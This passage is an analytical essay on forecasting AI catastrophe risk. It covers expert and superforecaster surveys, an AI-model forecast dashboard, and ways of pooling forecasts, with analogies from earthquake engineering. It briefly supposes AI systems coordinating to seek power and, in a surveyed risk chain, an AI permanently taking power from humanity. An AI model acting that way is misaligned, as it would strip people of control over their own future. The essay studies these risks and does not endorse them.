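The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, asks about a much larger disaster. It regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey of May and June 2026, described in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about an AI-related catastrophe within five years. The catastrophe counts only if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, about 820 million, are dead by its end. Read literally, this includes people who would have died anyway. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, or 300 million in five years, so the catastrophe itself might have to kill only about 520 million.

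In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median expert gave this event a probability of 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. These three forecasts are consistent with one another, because each is equivalent to between 0.07 and 0.08 per cent a year. The probabilities are much higher if the experts assume rapid AI progress. The medians also don't show how much uncertainty there is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts on all subjects, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

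The panel also considered a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent, and members of the public at 35 per cent.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, but takes at most one from each family. Every week each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. FRI then takes the median of their probabilities.

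On 10 September the models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47 per cent by 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. For 2050, the four answers ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The models put the chance within the next 12 months at 0.01 per cent, which implies that the yearly risk over the rest of the period to 2030 is about 14 times as high, an increase that a single yearly equivalent hides. The dashboard's forecasts are also not fully independent, because all four models came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a model that searches the web can retrieve the expert panel's published forecasts before producing its own.

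### Epidemics

Anterola and colleagues could not calculate expected harm for biological attacks, but FRI has estimated a point lower on the severity scale. Its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

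The marginal risk from AI without those safeguards is therefore 1.2 percentage points a year, or about one extra epidemic every 83 years. Each would kill at least 100,000 people, so the expected harm is at least 1,200 deaths a year. This is the kind of number that was missing for biology, but it comes entirely from judgement.

### What history suggests

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population in less than a decade. He found 11, all of them epidemics, wars or famines, which is a rate of about 2 per cent a year. For events that killed 10 per cent, he puts the rate at about 0.2 per cent a year, because in this range the frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed.

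At 0.2 per cent a year, only about one such event should have happened since 1500, so the figure relies heavily on the fitted pattern. Steinhardt also thinks the early records are incomplete, which would make the true rates higher. On the other hand, the world has been unusually calm since about 1960.

His rates cover every cause of death, and no new technology has yet been the main cause of a catastrophe on this scale. He doesn't think this makes AI safe, because AI resembles past causes in some ways. It can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and AI systems could coordinate to seek power, as armies do.

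The median forecast among FRI's experts was a 4.2 per cent chance that a catastrophe of any kind kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, or about 0.17 per cent a year, which is close to Steinhardt's historical rate. Their median for AI alone was 2 per cent, nearly half of the 4.2 per cent. Together, the two medians suggest that the experts expect wars, pandemics and everything else to be about half as dangerous as Steinhardt's rate implies.

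### Estimates of extinction

Individuals who give public estimates usually estimate the chance of extinction, the far end of the curve. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. FRI reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated 25 per cent within the next few decades. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent "not unreasonable". But Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) notes that Hinton also said nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

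Groups of forecasters have mostly given lower figures. Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, describes the institute's 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) puts the superforecasters' estimate of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1 per cent, and their estimate for extinction at 0.38 per cent. The tournament's AI experts put extinction at about 3 per cent. In 2023, a separate group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200.

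The table collects the main points, with yearly equivalents counted from the date of each survey.

| Severity | Period | Who was asked | Result | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | to 2050 | FRI's expert panel | 62% | 3.9% |
| 100,000 deaths in a human-caused epidemic | one year | Biology and biosecurity experts | 0.3%, or 1.5% with very capable AI | the same |
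| 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | to 2030 | Delphi experts | at least 10% for each of 18 risks | at least 2.1% |
| A tenth of humanity | to 2030 | FRI's expert panel | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| A tenth of humanity | to 2050 | FRI's expert panel | 2% | 0.08% |
| A tenth of humanity | to 2100 | FRI's expert panel | 5% | 0.07% |
| A tenth of humanity | to 2030 | Four AI models | 0.47% | 0.11% |
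| A tenth of humanity | to 2050 | Four AI models | 6% | 0.25% |
| A tenth of humanity | to 2100 | Four AI models | 12.3% | 0.18% |
| A tenth of humanity | to 2100 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction | to 2100 | Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Extinction | to 2100 | Tournament AI experts | about 3% | 0.04% |
| Extinction | ten years | Evan Hubinger | over 10% | over 1% |

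### Do the points fit one curve?

An exceedance curve can't rise as the level of harm increases, so no single curve passes through all the points. Hubinger's yearly probability that AI kills everyone is about 15 times the expert panel's probability that it kills a tenth of humanity. These forecasts can't both be right, though Hubinger and the panel may each have a consistent curve in mind.

Some of the other points are out of order too. The Delphi experts' figure for a million deaths or comparable harm is higher than the biology experts' figure for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The tournament's AI experts also thought extinction more likely than its superforecasters thought the death of a tenth of humanity. But the broad trend is downwards, so it is worth asking how fast the curve might fall. Many curves for disasters are close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, where $F(N)$ is proportional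 to $N^{-\alpha}$. The number $\alpha$ is the *tail exponent*, and a smaller one means a heavier tail. Two points are enough to calculate it. Joining the Delphi study's 10 per cent at 1 million deaths to the panel's 0.3 per cent at 820 million gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(0.10/0.003)}{\ln(820{,}000{,}000/1{,}000{,}000)} \approx 0.52$$

With this exponent, events with ten times as many deaths are only about 3.3 times rarer, compared with ten times rarer in Steinhardt's historical data. If the exponent for AI were this low, the largest catastrophes would account for most of the average harm.

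There are good reasons not to believe this result. The calculation treats the Delphi figure as the probability of a million deaths, although an outcome can meet the threshold without any deaths. If only a tenth of that 10 per cent came from outcomes with a million deaths, the exponent would drop to 0.18. The 10 per cent also covers only one category of risk, while FRI's panel considered AI as a whole. Using the highest-rated category, at 21.5 per cent, raises the exponent to 0.64. Finally, the Delphi researchers report the mean of their experts' answers, which a few very high answers can pull up, while FRI reports the median.

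The surveys also equate deaths with money at very different rates. In the Delphi study, $100 billion counts the same as a million deaths, or $100,000 a death. In the forecasts of smaller incidents on FRI's dashboard, $220 billion counts the same as 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million a death. In the panel's question about smaller events, $100 billion counts the same as 50 deaths, or $2 billion a death. An accident could easily kill 50 people without costing anywhere near $100 billion, so the forecast for that question is mostly about deaths. A cyberattack could more easily cost $100 billion than kill a million people, so the Delphi forecasts are probably in large part about financial losses.

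The two panels' forecasts also conflict. FRI's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurs by then, happens by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031. Any single event with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage would also meet FRI's definition, so its probability should be no higher than that. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5 per cent by 2030 to dangerous capabilities alone. Intangible harms and losses that build up over several years could explain the difference, or the Delphi experts may simply be more worried.

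Using only FRI's panel avoids mixing groups of people. Its forecasts for 2050 were 62 per cent for the smaller event and 2 per cent for the death of a tenth of humanity. Converted to yearly frequencies, they give an exponent of about 0.23. A straight line between them would put the chance of an event with a million deaths at about 2 per cent over five years, a fifth of the lowest figure for the 18 Delphi risks. But there is little reason to expect a straight line over such a range. A fault in hospital software could kill 50 people, and the frequency of such faults is almost no guide to how often AI might kill hundreds of millions. Even Steinhardt's historical curve bends, with events that killed 0.1 per cent of humanity only four times as frequent as those that killed 1 per cent, rather than ten times.

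### How the question changes the answer

The form of a question can greatly affect people's estimates of small probabilities. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports a survey of the public that Karger and colleagues at FRI ran after the 2022 tournament. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100. Those who saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

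It isn't obvious which answer is closer to what people believe. On a percentage scale, someone who thinks a risk is far below 1 per cent may still answer 1 per cent because it looks like the smallest natural answer. But the examples may have acted as *anchors*, numbers that pull later estimates towards them even when they are irrelevant. The effect is probably smaller for AI experts because they are more used to thinking about these risks, though there is no reason to suppose it is zero.

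The Delphi study's scale may also have affected its results, because people who divide 100 points among several boxes tend to put something in each, which psychologists call partition dependence. An expert with no firm opinion might give 20 points to each of the five levels, including "catastrophic". If a quarter of the experts did this and the rest gave that level zero, the average would be 5 per cent. All 24 risks scored at least that, even with safeguards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes among them exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. Their scores could reflect the possibility of catastrophic damage to rights or democracy, or they could result from the layout of the form.

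The Delphi researchers describe their averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 per cent mark. After a pilot in which "catastrophic" began at $10 billion, they raised the threshold to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They also note that experts who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, and that each expert rated only their own specialities.

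Showing experts each other's answers between rounds can correct misunderstandings, and anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues. But experts may still anchor on the group's average.

### How accurate are the forecasters?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting testable by asking for precise predictions with deadlines and then waiting to see who was right. Harford notes that this method is not wholly satisfactory for predictions of human extinction, because no one would be left to check a correct one.

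Waiting to see what happens is not much help in judging forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose that 100 unrelated disasters each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year. Alice correctly gives each of them 0.1 per cent and Bob gives each of them 1 per cent. There is a 90 per cent chance that none happens. Forecasters are commonly scored by the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If none of the disasters happens, Bob's penalty is 0.0001 a question, which is trivial beside the 0.25 he would get for saying 50 per cent about an election. Alice does slightly better, and somebody who declared all 100 disasters impossible does best. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can tell 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent.

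This limits what we can infer from the AI models' record. FRI reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on its test of forecasting ability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but says it is an open question how far this success carries over to unusual ones. Questions about an unprecedented catastrophe up to 74 years away are very unusual.

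Superforecasters have the same problem, although they tend to give lower figures than experts. Judging by their record, they seem generally less prone to exaggeration. But experts may know something about AI that generalists miss, and no outcome so far can show which group is right about extinction. According to The Irish Times, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but takes the wide disagreement as a sign that "we are clueless".

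Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such numbers at all. They say that a probability does not justify a policy by itself, and that these probabilities do not come from any validated model or method. In their view, a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, which it cannot give if the policy rests on a guess. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's panel.

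The British line for chemical plants, $0.01/N$, becomes extremely strict when extended to 820 million deaths. It allows one event of that severity in 82 billion years, and nobody could show that any powerful technology meets such a limit. The panel's forecast for 2030 is about 55 million times above the line, and it would still be 73 times above if divided by 750,000, the gap between the two forms of the question about extinction. These margins mostly reflect how strict the line is, so they are a weak reason to act on a forecast that may be inaccurate. A better case for acting on a rough forecast would compare the cost of a particular safeguard with the harm it might prevent, though the result would again depend on the forecast probability.

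Forecasts of smaller events are easier to defend because we will eventually be able to check them. FRI's experts think that if AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, there is an even chance that it will happen by 2035. Harford sees this as an advantage of the dashboard, which also covers losses small enough to observe, and he thinks we might well learn something about larger risks from them. How much we can learn depends on the shape of the curve between the small events and the large ones, which nobody has been able to estimate.

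## Averages over scenarios, models and experts

The Delphi researchers reported the mean of their experts' answers, while FRI reported the median. Choosing between the mean and the median can change a pooled probability by a factor of 10,000. People also use "averaging" to describe combining results across scenarios or models, and each of the three operations loses different information.

*Averaging over severities* within a single model gives expected annual harm. This total counts catastrophic harm in full but doesn't show whether there is any, so Systems A, B and C all have the same total of 100 deaths a year. Common harms can also outweigh catastrophic ones. In Anterola and colleagues' estimate for cyberattacks, frequent and fairly simple crime makes up 73 per cent of the total.

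An analyst who doesn't know which model is right can *average over models or future worlds*. She may have one model in which AI systems stay easy to control and another in which they don't, or she may be unsure how fast AI will progress. She gives each possibility a weight and averages the results. The average doesn't distinguish a system known to have a 1 per cent risk of disaster from one with a 10 per cent chance of having a 10 per cent risk and no risk otherwise.

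*Averaging over experts* combines several people's opinions but hides how much they disagree and why. An expert's estimate is also harder to interpret than a model's. Two experts may disagree because they expect different futures, or because one of them makes arithmetic errors.

An analyst who uses the arithmetic mean throughout, with fixed weights, can average in any order, and the worst outcomes keep their full weight in the final figure. Other averaging rules don't guarantee both.

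### Nine experts against one

Suppose that ten experts estimate the probability that AI kills a billion people in a given year. Nine of them say 1 in a million. The tenth, Dora, says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 10^{-6} + 10^{-1}}{10} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1 per cent. The median, the middle of the answers in order of size, is 1 in a million. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together:

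$$\left((10^{-6})^9 \times 10^{-1}\right)^{1/10} = 10^{-5.5}$$

or about 3 in a million. The table shows what each result implies for expected deaths, and how it changes if the experts change their minds.

| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled yearly probability | 1% | 1 in a million | 3.2 in a million |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 million | 1,000 | about 3,200 |
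| If Dora says 1 in 100 instead | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 2.5 in a million |
| If the nine say 1 in a billion instead | 1% | 1 in a billion | 6.3 in a billion |

Dora's estimate accounts for 99.99 per cent of the arithmetic mean, so the mean keeps her tail almost intact but barely reflects the other nine experts. They could all lower their estimates a thousandfold without visibly changing the result. The median and the geometric mean have the opposite fault, because they stay close to the nine experts' estimates and almost eliminate the effect of Dora's.

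The analyst should also pool probabilities for the period she cares about. If Dora is right, a catastrophe within 50 years is almost certain, and if the others are right it is very unlikely, so the arithmetic mean of the ten 50-year probabilities is about 10 per cent. Compounding the pooled yearly figure of 1 per cent over 50 years gives about 40 per cent, which is far too high.

### Arguments for each rule

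The case for the arithmetic mean comes from the basic rules of probability. If there is a one in ten chance that Dora's estimate of 10 per cent is correct, and otherwise the others' much lower estimates are correct, then the probability of a catastrophe next year is about 1 per cent. But the one in ten weight has to be justified. If Dora had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the pooled figure would be about 0.1 per cent. Equal weights also give great influence to anyone who exaggerates, or who enters 10 per cent by mistake instead of 1 in 10 million.

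The median protects against such mistakes because no single answer can move it far when most of the others agree. But even a large minority may have no effect on it. If three more of the ten experts switched to Dora's estimate, the median would still be 1 in a million, while the arithmetic mean would rise to 4 per cent.

Medians also don't add up across risks. If three experts each assign a 10 per cent probability to a different kind of AI catastrophe and zero to the other two kinds, the median for every kind is zero. A report that lists the medians would show no risk, although every expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10 per cent.

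Supporters of the geometric mean usually apply it to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With $o_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$ for expert $i$, the pooled odds are

$$o = (o_1 \times o_2 \times \cdots \times o_n)^{1/n}$$

Taking the geometric mean of experts' odds avoids an inconsistency that arises when taking the geometric mean of their probabilities. If two experts give an event probabilities of 10 and 90 per cent, the geometric mean is 30 per cent for the event and 30 per cent against it, which don't add up to 100 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds gives 50 per cent for each.

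This rule gives the same answer whether the analyst pools before or after the experts see new evidence. If the same two experts see a warning sign that appears in 90 per cent of worlds heading for catastrophe and 10 per cent of other worlds, Bayes' theorem raises their probabilities to 50 and 98.8 per cent. Pooling odds gives 90 per cent in either order. The arithmetic mean with equal weights gives 90 per cent if she pools first and 74 per cent if she pools afterwards. A supporter of the arithmetic mean can reply that the weights should have changed too, because the pessimist was more confident that the sign would appear. If his weight rises from 50 to 82 per cent, as Bayes' theorem requires, pooling afterwards also gives 90 per cent.

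Geometric pooling seems best when experts are estimating the same quantity from different evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It works badly when they have rival pictures of the world, because at most one of those pictures can be right. When one expert's estimate is 100,000 times as high as everyone else's, as Dora's is, the experts probably have different pictures of the world, and the arithmetic mean with carefully chosen weights is better. A single estimate of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are.

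### The argument of "Dissolving AI Risk"

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies similar reasoning to uncertainty about how a catastrophe would happen. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose own central estimate of the risk was 15 per cent. The essay's best estimate of the risk from an AI out of human control is 1.6 per cent if somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also claims that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

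The essay's first premise is that a catastrophe requires every event in a chain to happen. The chain comes from a 2021 model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The essay reports its own survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents were asked how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
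|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gains the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently takes power from nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
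| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six steps multiplied together | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked for the overall risk directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The second premise is that people are very uncertain about the probabilities of these steps, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The third is that high and low values don't cancel out when they are multiplied. Six steps at 60 per cent each give an overall risk of 4.7 per cent. Raising one step to 100 per cent increases the overall risk to 7.8 per cent, while lowering one to 6 per cent reduces it to 0.47 per cent. Because no step can exceed 100 per cent, one high value can only raise the overall risk a little, but one low value is enough to make the whole chain unlikely.

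The author simulated 5,000 possible worlds by drawing one survey answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3 per cent. The geometric mean, calculated with odds, was 1.6 per cent, and the arithmetic mean was 9.65 per cent.

The distribution is skewed, so most of the simulated worlds have a risk below the mean. Anyone weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it would prevent still needs the arithmetic mean rather than the 1.6 per cent figure, because a catastrophe does just as much harm in a rare dangerous world as in a common one. In about 5 per cent of the worlds the risk was 50 per cent or more. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6.

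Uncertainty about independent factors also doesn't lower the arithmetic mean of their product, which equals the product of their means. The table's 18.7 per cent came from pooling the odds for each step. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the same answers gives about 9.7 per cent, almost exactly the simulation's result. The apparent fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent therefore comes from changing the averaging rule twice, and neither change is evidence that AI is safer.

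The simulation also assumes that the steps are independent, although somebody who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about the others. Suppose there are three steps, and one expert gives each a probability of 10 per cent while another gives each 90 per cent. Their overall risks are 0.1 and 73 per cent, with an average of about 36 per cent. Mixing their answers at random produces combinations that neither expert believes in, and the average falls to 12.5 per cent. In the actual survey, multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives an arithmetic mean of about 17.3 per cent and a geometric mean of about 2.3 per cent. Mixing the answers seems to have nearly halved the arithmetic mean, although missing answers may explain some of the difference.

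The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few very low answers. Removing the highest and lowest 10 per cent of answers to each question raised it from 1.6 to about 7 per cent. The chain itself is also open to dispute. If avoiding catastrophe requires several safeguards all to work, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion, that uncertainty about the safeguards would make most worlds more dangerous than the average. For example, six safeguards that each work with 60 per cent probability all work only 4.7 per cent of the time.

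### When the spread changes a decision

The essay recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. This advice is sounder than the essay's headline figure. Such research can be worthwhile even though the spread of possible risks doesn't change the mean.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous and a 90 per cent chance that it is harmless. If it is dangerous, it has a 10 per cent risk of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The mean risk is 1 per cent and the expected loss is $10 billion. A safeguard that removes the risk completely costs $15 billion, so on the mean alone it isn't worth buying. Suppose a test could show whether the system is dangerous. The owner would then buy the safeguard only if the system was dangerous, at an average cost of $1.5 billion. The test is therefore worth up to $8.5 billion, whereas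 it would be worth nothing if everyone already knew that the risk was exactly 1 per cent.

The spread also matters when a safeguard works better in some worlds than others. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of a mild world with a risk of 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of a severe world with a risk of 10 per cent, so the mean risk is 1.09 per cent. A filter removes 90 per cent of the risk in the mild world and none in the severe one. On average it removes 81 per cent of the risk, and applying that figure to the mean would give a reduction of 0.88 percentage points. The true reduction is 0.08 points, because the filter fails in the severe world, which accounts for nearly all the mean risk. A safeguard that did nothing in the mild world but halved the risk in the severe one would reduce the mean by 0.5 points.

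For a single choice with no chance to learn more, a decision-maker who wants to minimise expected harm needs only the mean harm under each option.

### Mean and percentile curves for earthquakes

Earthquake engineers have argued for decades over which average of seismic hazard curves to use. A seismic hazard curve is an exceedance curve for the strength of ground shaking. Engineers rarely agree on a single model of the faults and the ground, so they draw a *logic tree*, whose weighted branches stand for rival assumptions. Each path through the tree produces its own hazard curve. A nuclear plant needs one design, so the engineers have to reduce these curves to one.

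Seismic hazard analysts can take the mean frequency at each strength of shaking, or a percentile. 84 per cent of the weight lies at or below the 84th percentile curve. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, mention both as ways of allowing for uncertainty in a design. They also describe two large American studies of nuclear sites, from around 1990, which produced broadly similar median curves. One team was much less certain, however, which made its mean hazard significantly higher. Cornell, who compared the studies in 1992, suggested correcting a poorly constrained study by multiplying its median by the ratio of mean to median in better ones.

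Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for using percentiles instead of the mean. In their view, the weights on the branches express judgements about models and should not be treated as probabilities, which makes a weighted mean hard to interpret. The mean can also depend heavily on extreme assumptions. In *The Need for Upper Bounds on Seismic Ground Motion* (2004), they and Strasser had already raised a related problem with the usual model of how ground motion varies, which has no upper limit. They warned that uncertainty rather than physics then drives the estimated hazard for very rare earthquakes, and they wanted engineers to cut off the distribution at a point based on the physical processes involved.

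McGuire, Cornell and Toro disagree in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*. They say that if a decision requires a single representation of the hazard, the mean is always preferable to a percentile because it fits modern interpretations of probability, existing safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Musson's *Against fractiles* (2005) also opposes percentile curves, which engineers call fractiles.

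One reason to prefer the mean is that a percentile depends on whether the analyst classes her uncertainty as chance or as ignorance. Anna and Ben, the two analysts from earlier, both give a disaster a 1 in 10,000 chance next year. Anna is sure of the rate, so her 84th percentile is also 1 in 10,000. Ben is 99 per cent sure that the system is harmless, so his 84th percentile is zero. A regulator who used percentiles would call Ben's system safe, even though Ben and Anna would accept the same bet on a disaster. The same problem arises with the ten experts, whose answers have an 84th percentile of 1 in a million.

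A high percentile may be less cautious than the mean, even with a smooth spread of opinion. Suppose uncertainty about a frequency follows a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the median, while the 84th percentile is about $e^{\sigma}$ times the median, so the mean is higher when $\sigma$ exceeds about 2.

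| $\sigma$ | 95th percentile divided by 5th | 84th percentile divided by median | Mean divided by median | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 69th |
| 2 | 720 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 84th |
| 3 | 19,000 | 20 | 90 | 93rd |

The mean exceeds the 84th percentile when $\sigma$ is greater than 2, and estimates of AI risk can easily be this uncertain. But as the spread widens, the mean depends more on extreme values that nobody has checked, which is what worried those who preferred percentiles.

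The dispute over weights also matters for AI. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that the branches of real logic trees are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, as probabilities require. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this objection holds only if a branch means that a model is "true". An analyst could instead treat each weight as the probability that a model is the best of those available. Only one model can be the best, so the weights are consistent, but that model may still be poor.

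McGuire, Cornell and Toro have the better argument that, if a single number is used, it should be the mean. Engineers' experience also shows that a mean is hard to judge without the spread of estimates behind it, since two teams with the same median can have very different means. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared the uncertainty in 30 studies, nearly all for nuclear sites, and found that it was generally larger in seismically stable regions than in active ones. They recommend that engineers routinely calculate and report this uncertainty, which is not yet standard practice, but warn against anchoring on the spread in earlier studies.

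### Fast and slow AI progress

In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected forecasts for two scenarios separately instead of averaging over them. It asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's median expert forecasts for each scenario are shown here with the panel's overall forecasts.

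| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

FRI summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits 2050 and 2100 but understates the gap for 2030. The overall figure of 5 per cent by 2100 does not show how much the experts' estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. AI's share of the danger also changes. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30 per cent if it is slow. A government that prepares for the average of these scenarios might be poorly prepared for either rapid or slow progress.

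The speed of AI progress matters much less for frequent harm. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, an increase of 52 per cent. An estimate of expected harm made up mainly of fraud would therefore rise by about half between the slow and rapid scenarios, while the forecast risk of catastrophe would rise fivefold.

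Working out how much each world contributes to the overall risk requires the probability of each world, which FRI's surveys don't provide directly. In 2025, FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online forum post, pointed out that FRI had instead asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) notes that FRI then corrected the wording of its report.

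The difference can be large. An expert who is 60 per cent sure of slow progress might expect nearly the whole panel to agree on it in 2030, or might expect the panel to stay divided whatever happens. If 23 per cent were nevertheless the right probability for the rapid world, that world would contribute 2.3 of the 5 percentage points of risk by 2100, and 0.23 of the 0.3 points by 2030. These shares are rough, because medians don't combine the way means do.

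The speed of AI progress also differs from the uncertainties in a seismic logic tree, such as which model of a fault is true, because governments and companies could reduce it. Averaging over fast and slow progress hides how much slowing down might matter. The fivefold gap doesn't measure that effect, though, because a world with slow progress may be safer for other reasons, such as technical obstacles that also make AI easier to control. In their written comments, both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt, which suggests that speed causes at least part of the gap.

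Rapid AI progress would also bring benefits that a risk estimate leaves out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's forecasts for a rapid-progress scenario include over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down would have to compare the forecast harms and benefits in each scenario.

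### Which averages hide the tail

An arithmetic mean includes the tail, and a severe enough tail can determine almost all of the mean's value. The mean alone doesn't show which outcomes contribute most to it. If losses are very heavy-tailed, a mean calculated from records may never converge, however many records are added. A median or another percentile can leave the tail out, while a geometric mean includes it but greatly reduces its influence.

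| Average | Effect on the tail | What to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over severities | Counts in full, but the total doesn't show it | The exceedance curve, and the share of harm from the largest events |
| Mean over models or worlds | One dangerous model can supply nearly all of the result | Each model's result and weight |
| 84th percentile over models | Vanishes if the dangerous models have less than 16% of the weight | The mean and several other percentiles |
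| Mean over experts | One expert can supply nearly all of the result | Every answer, and the mean without the highest one |
| Median over experts | Vanishes if fewer than half of the experts expect it | Every answer, and the mean |
| Geometric mean over experts | Shrinks greatly if only a few experts expect it | Every answer, and the arithmetic mean |

Publishing the mean alongside the median shows readers when a minority of experts expects something far worse than the rest. For the ten experts, the mean is 10,000 times the median. Reports should also include the minority's reasons, so that readers can decide how much weight its view deserves.

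*Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* (Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues) reports that many earthquake-hazard studies already publish mean, median and percentile results, so readers can see the spread. Kwong and Jaiswal (2023) built an open-source tool, described in *Uses of epistemic uncertainties in the USGS National Seismic Hazard Models*, that lets users explore the uncertainty behind the US government's hazard models. A similar tool for AI forecasts could let readers choose how to weight the experts and different speeds of AI progress, and see how much the estimated risk changes.

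## Heavy-tailed losses and measures of the tail

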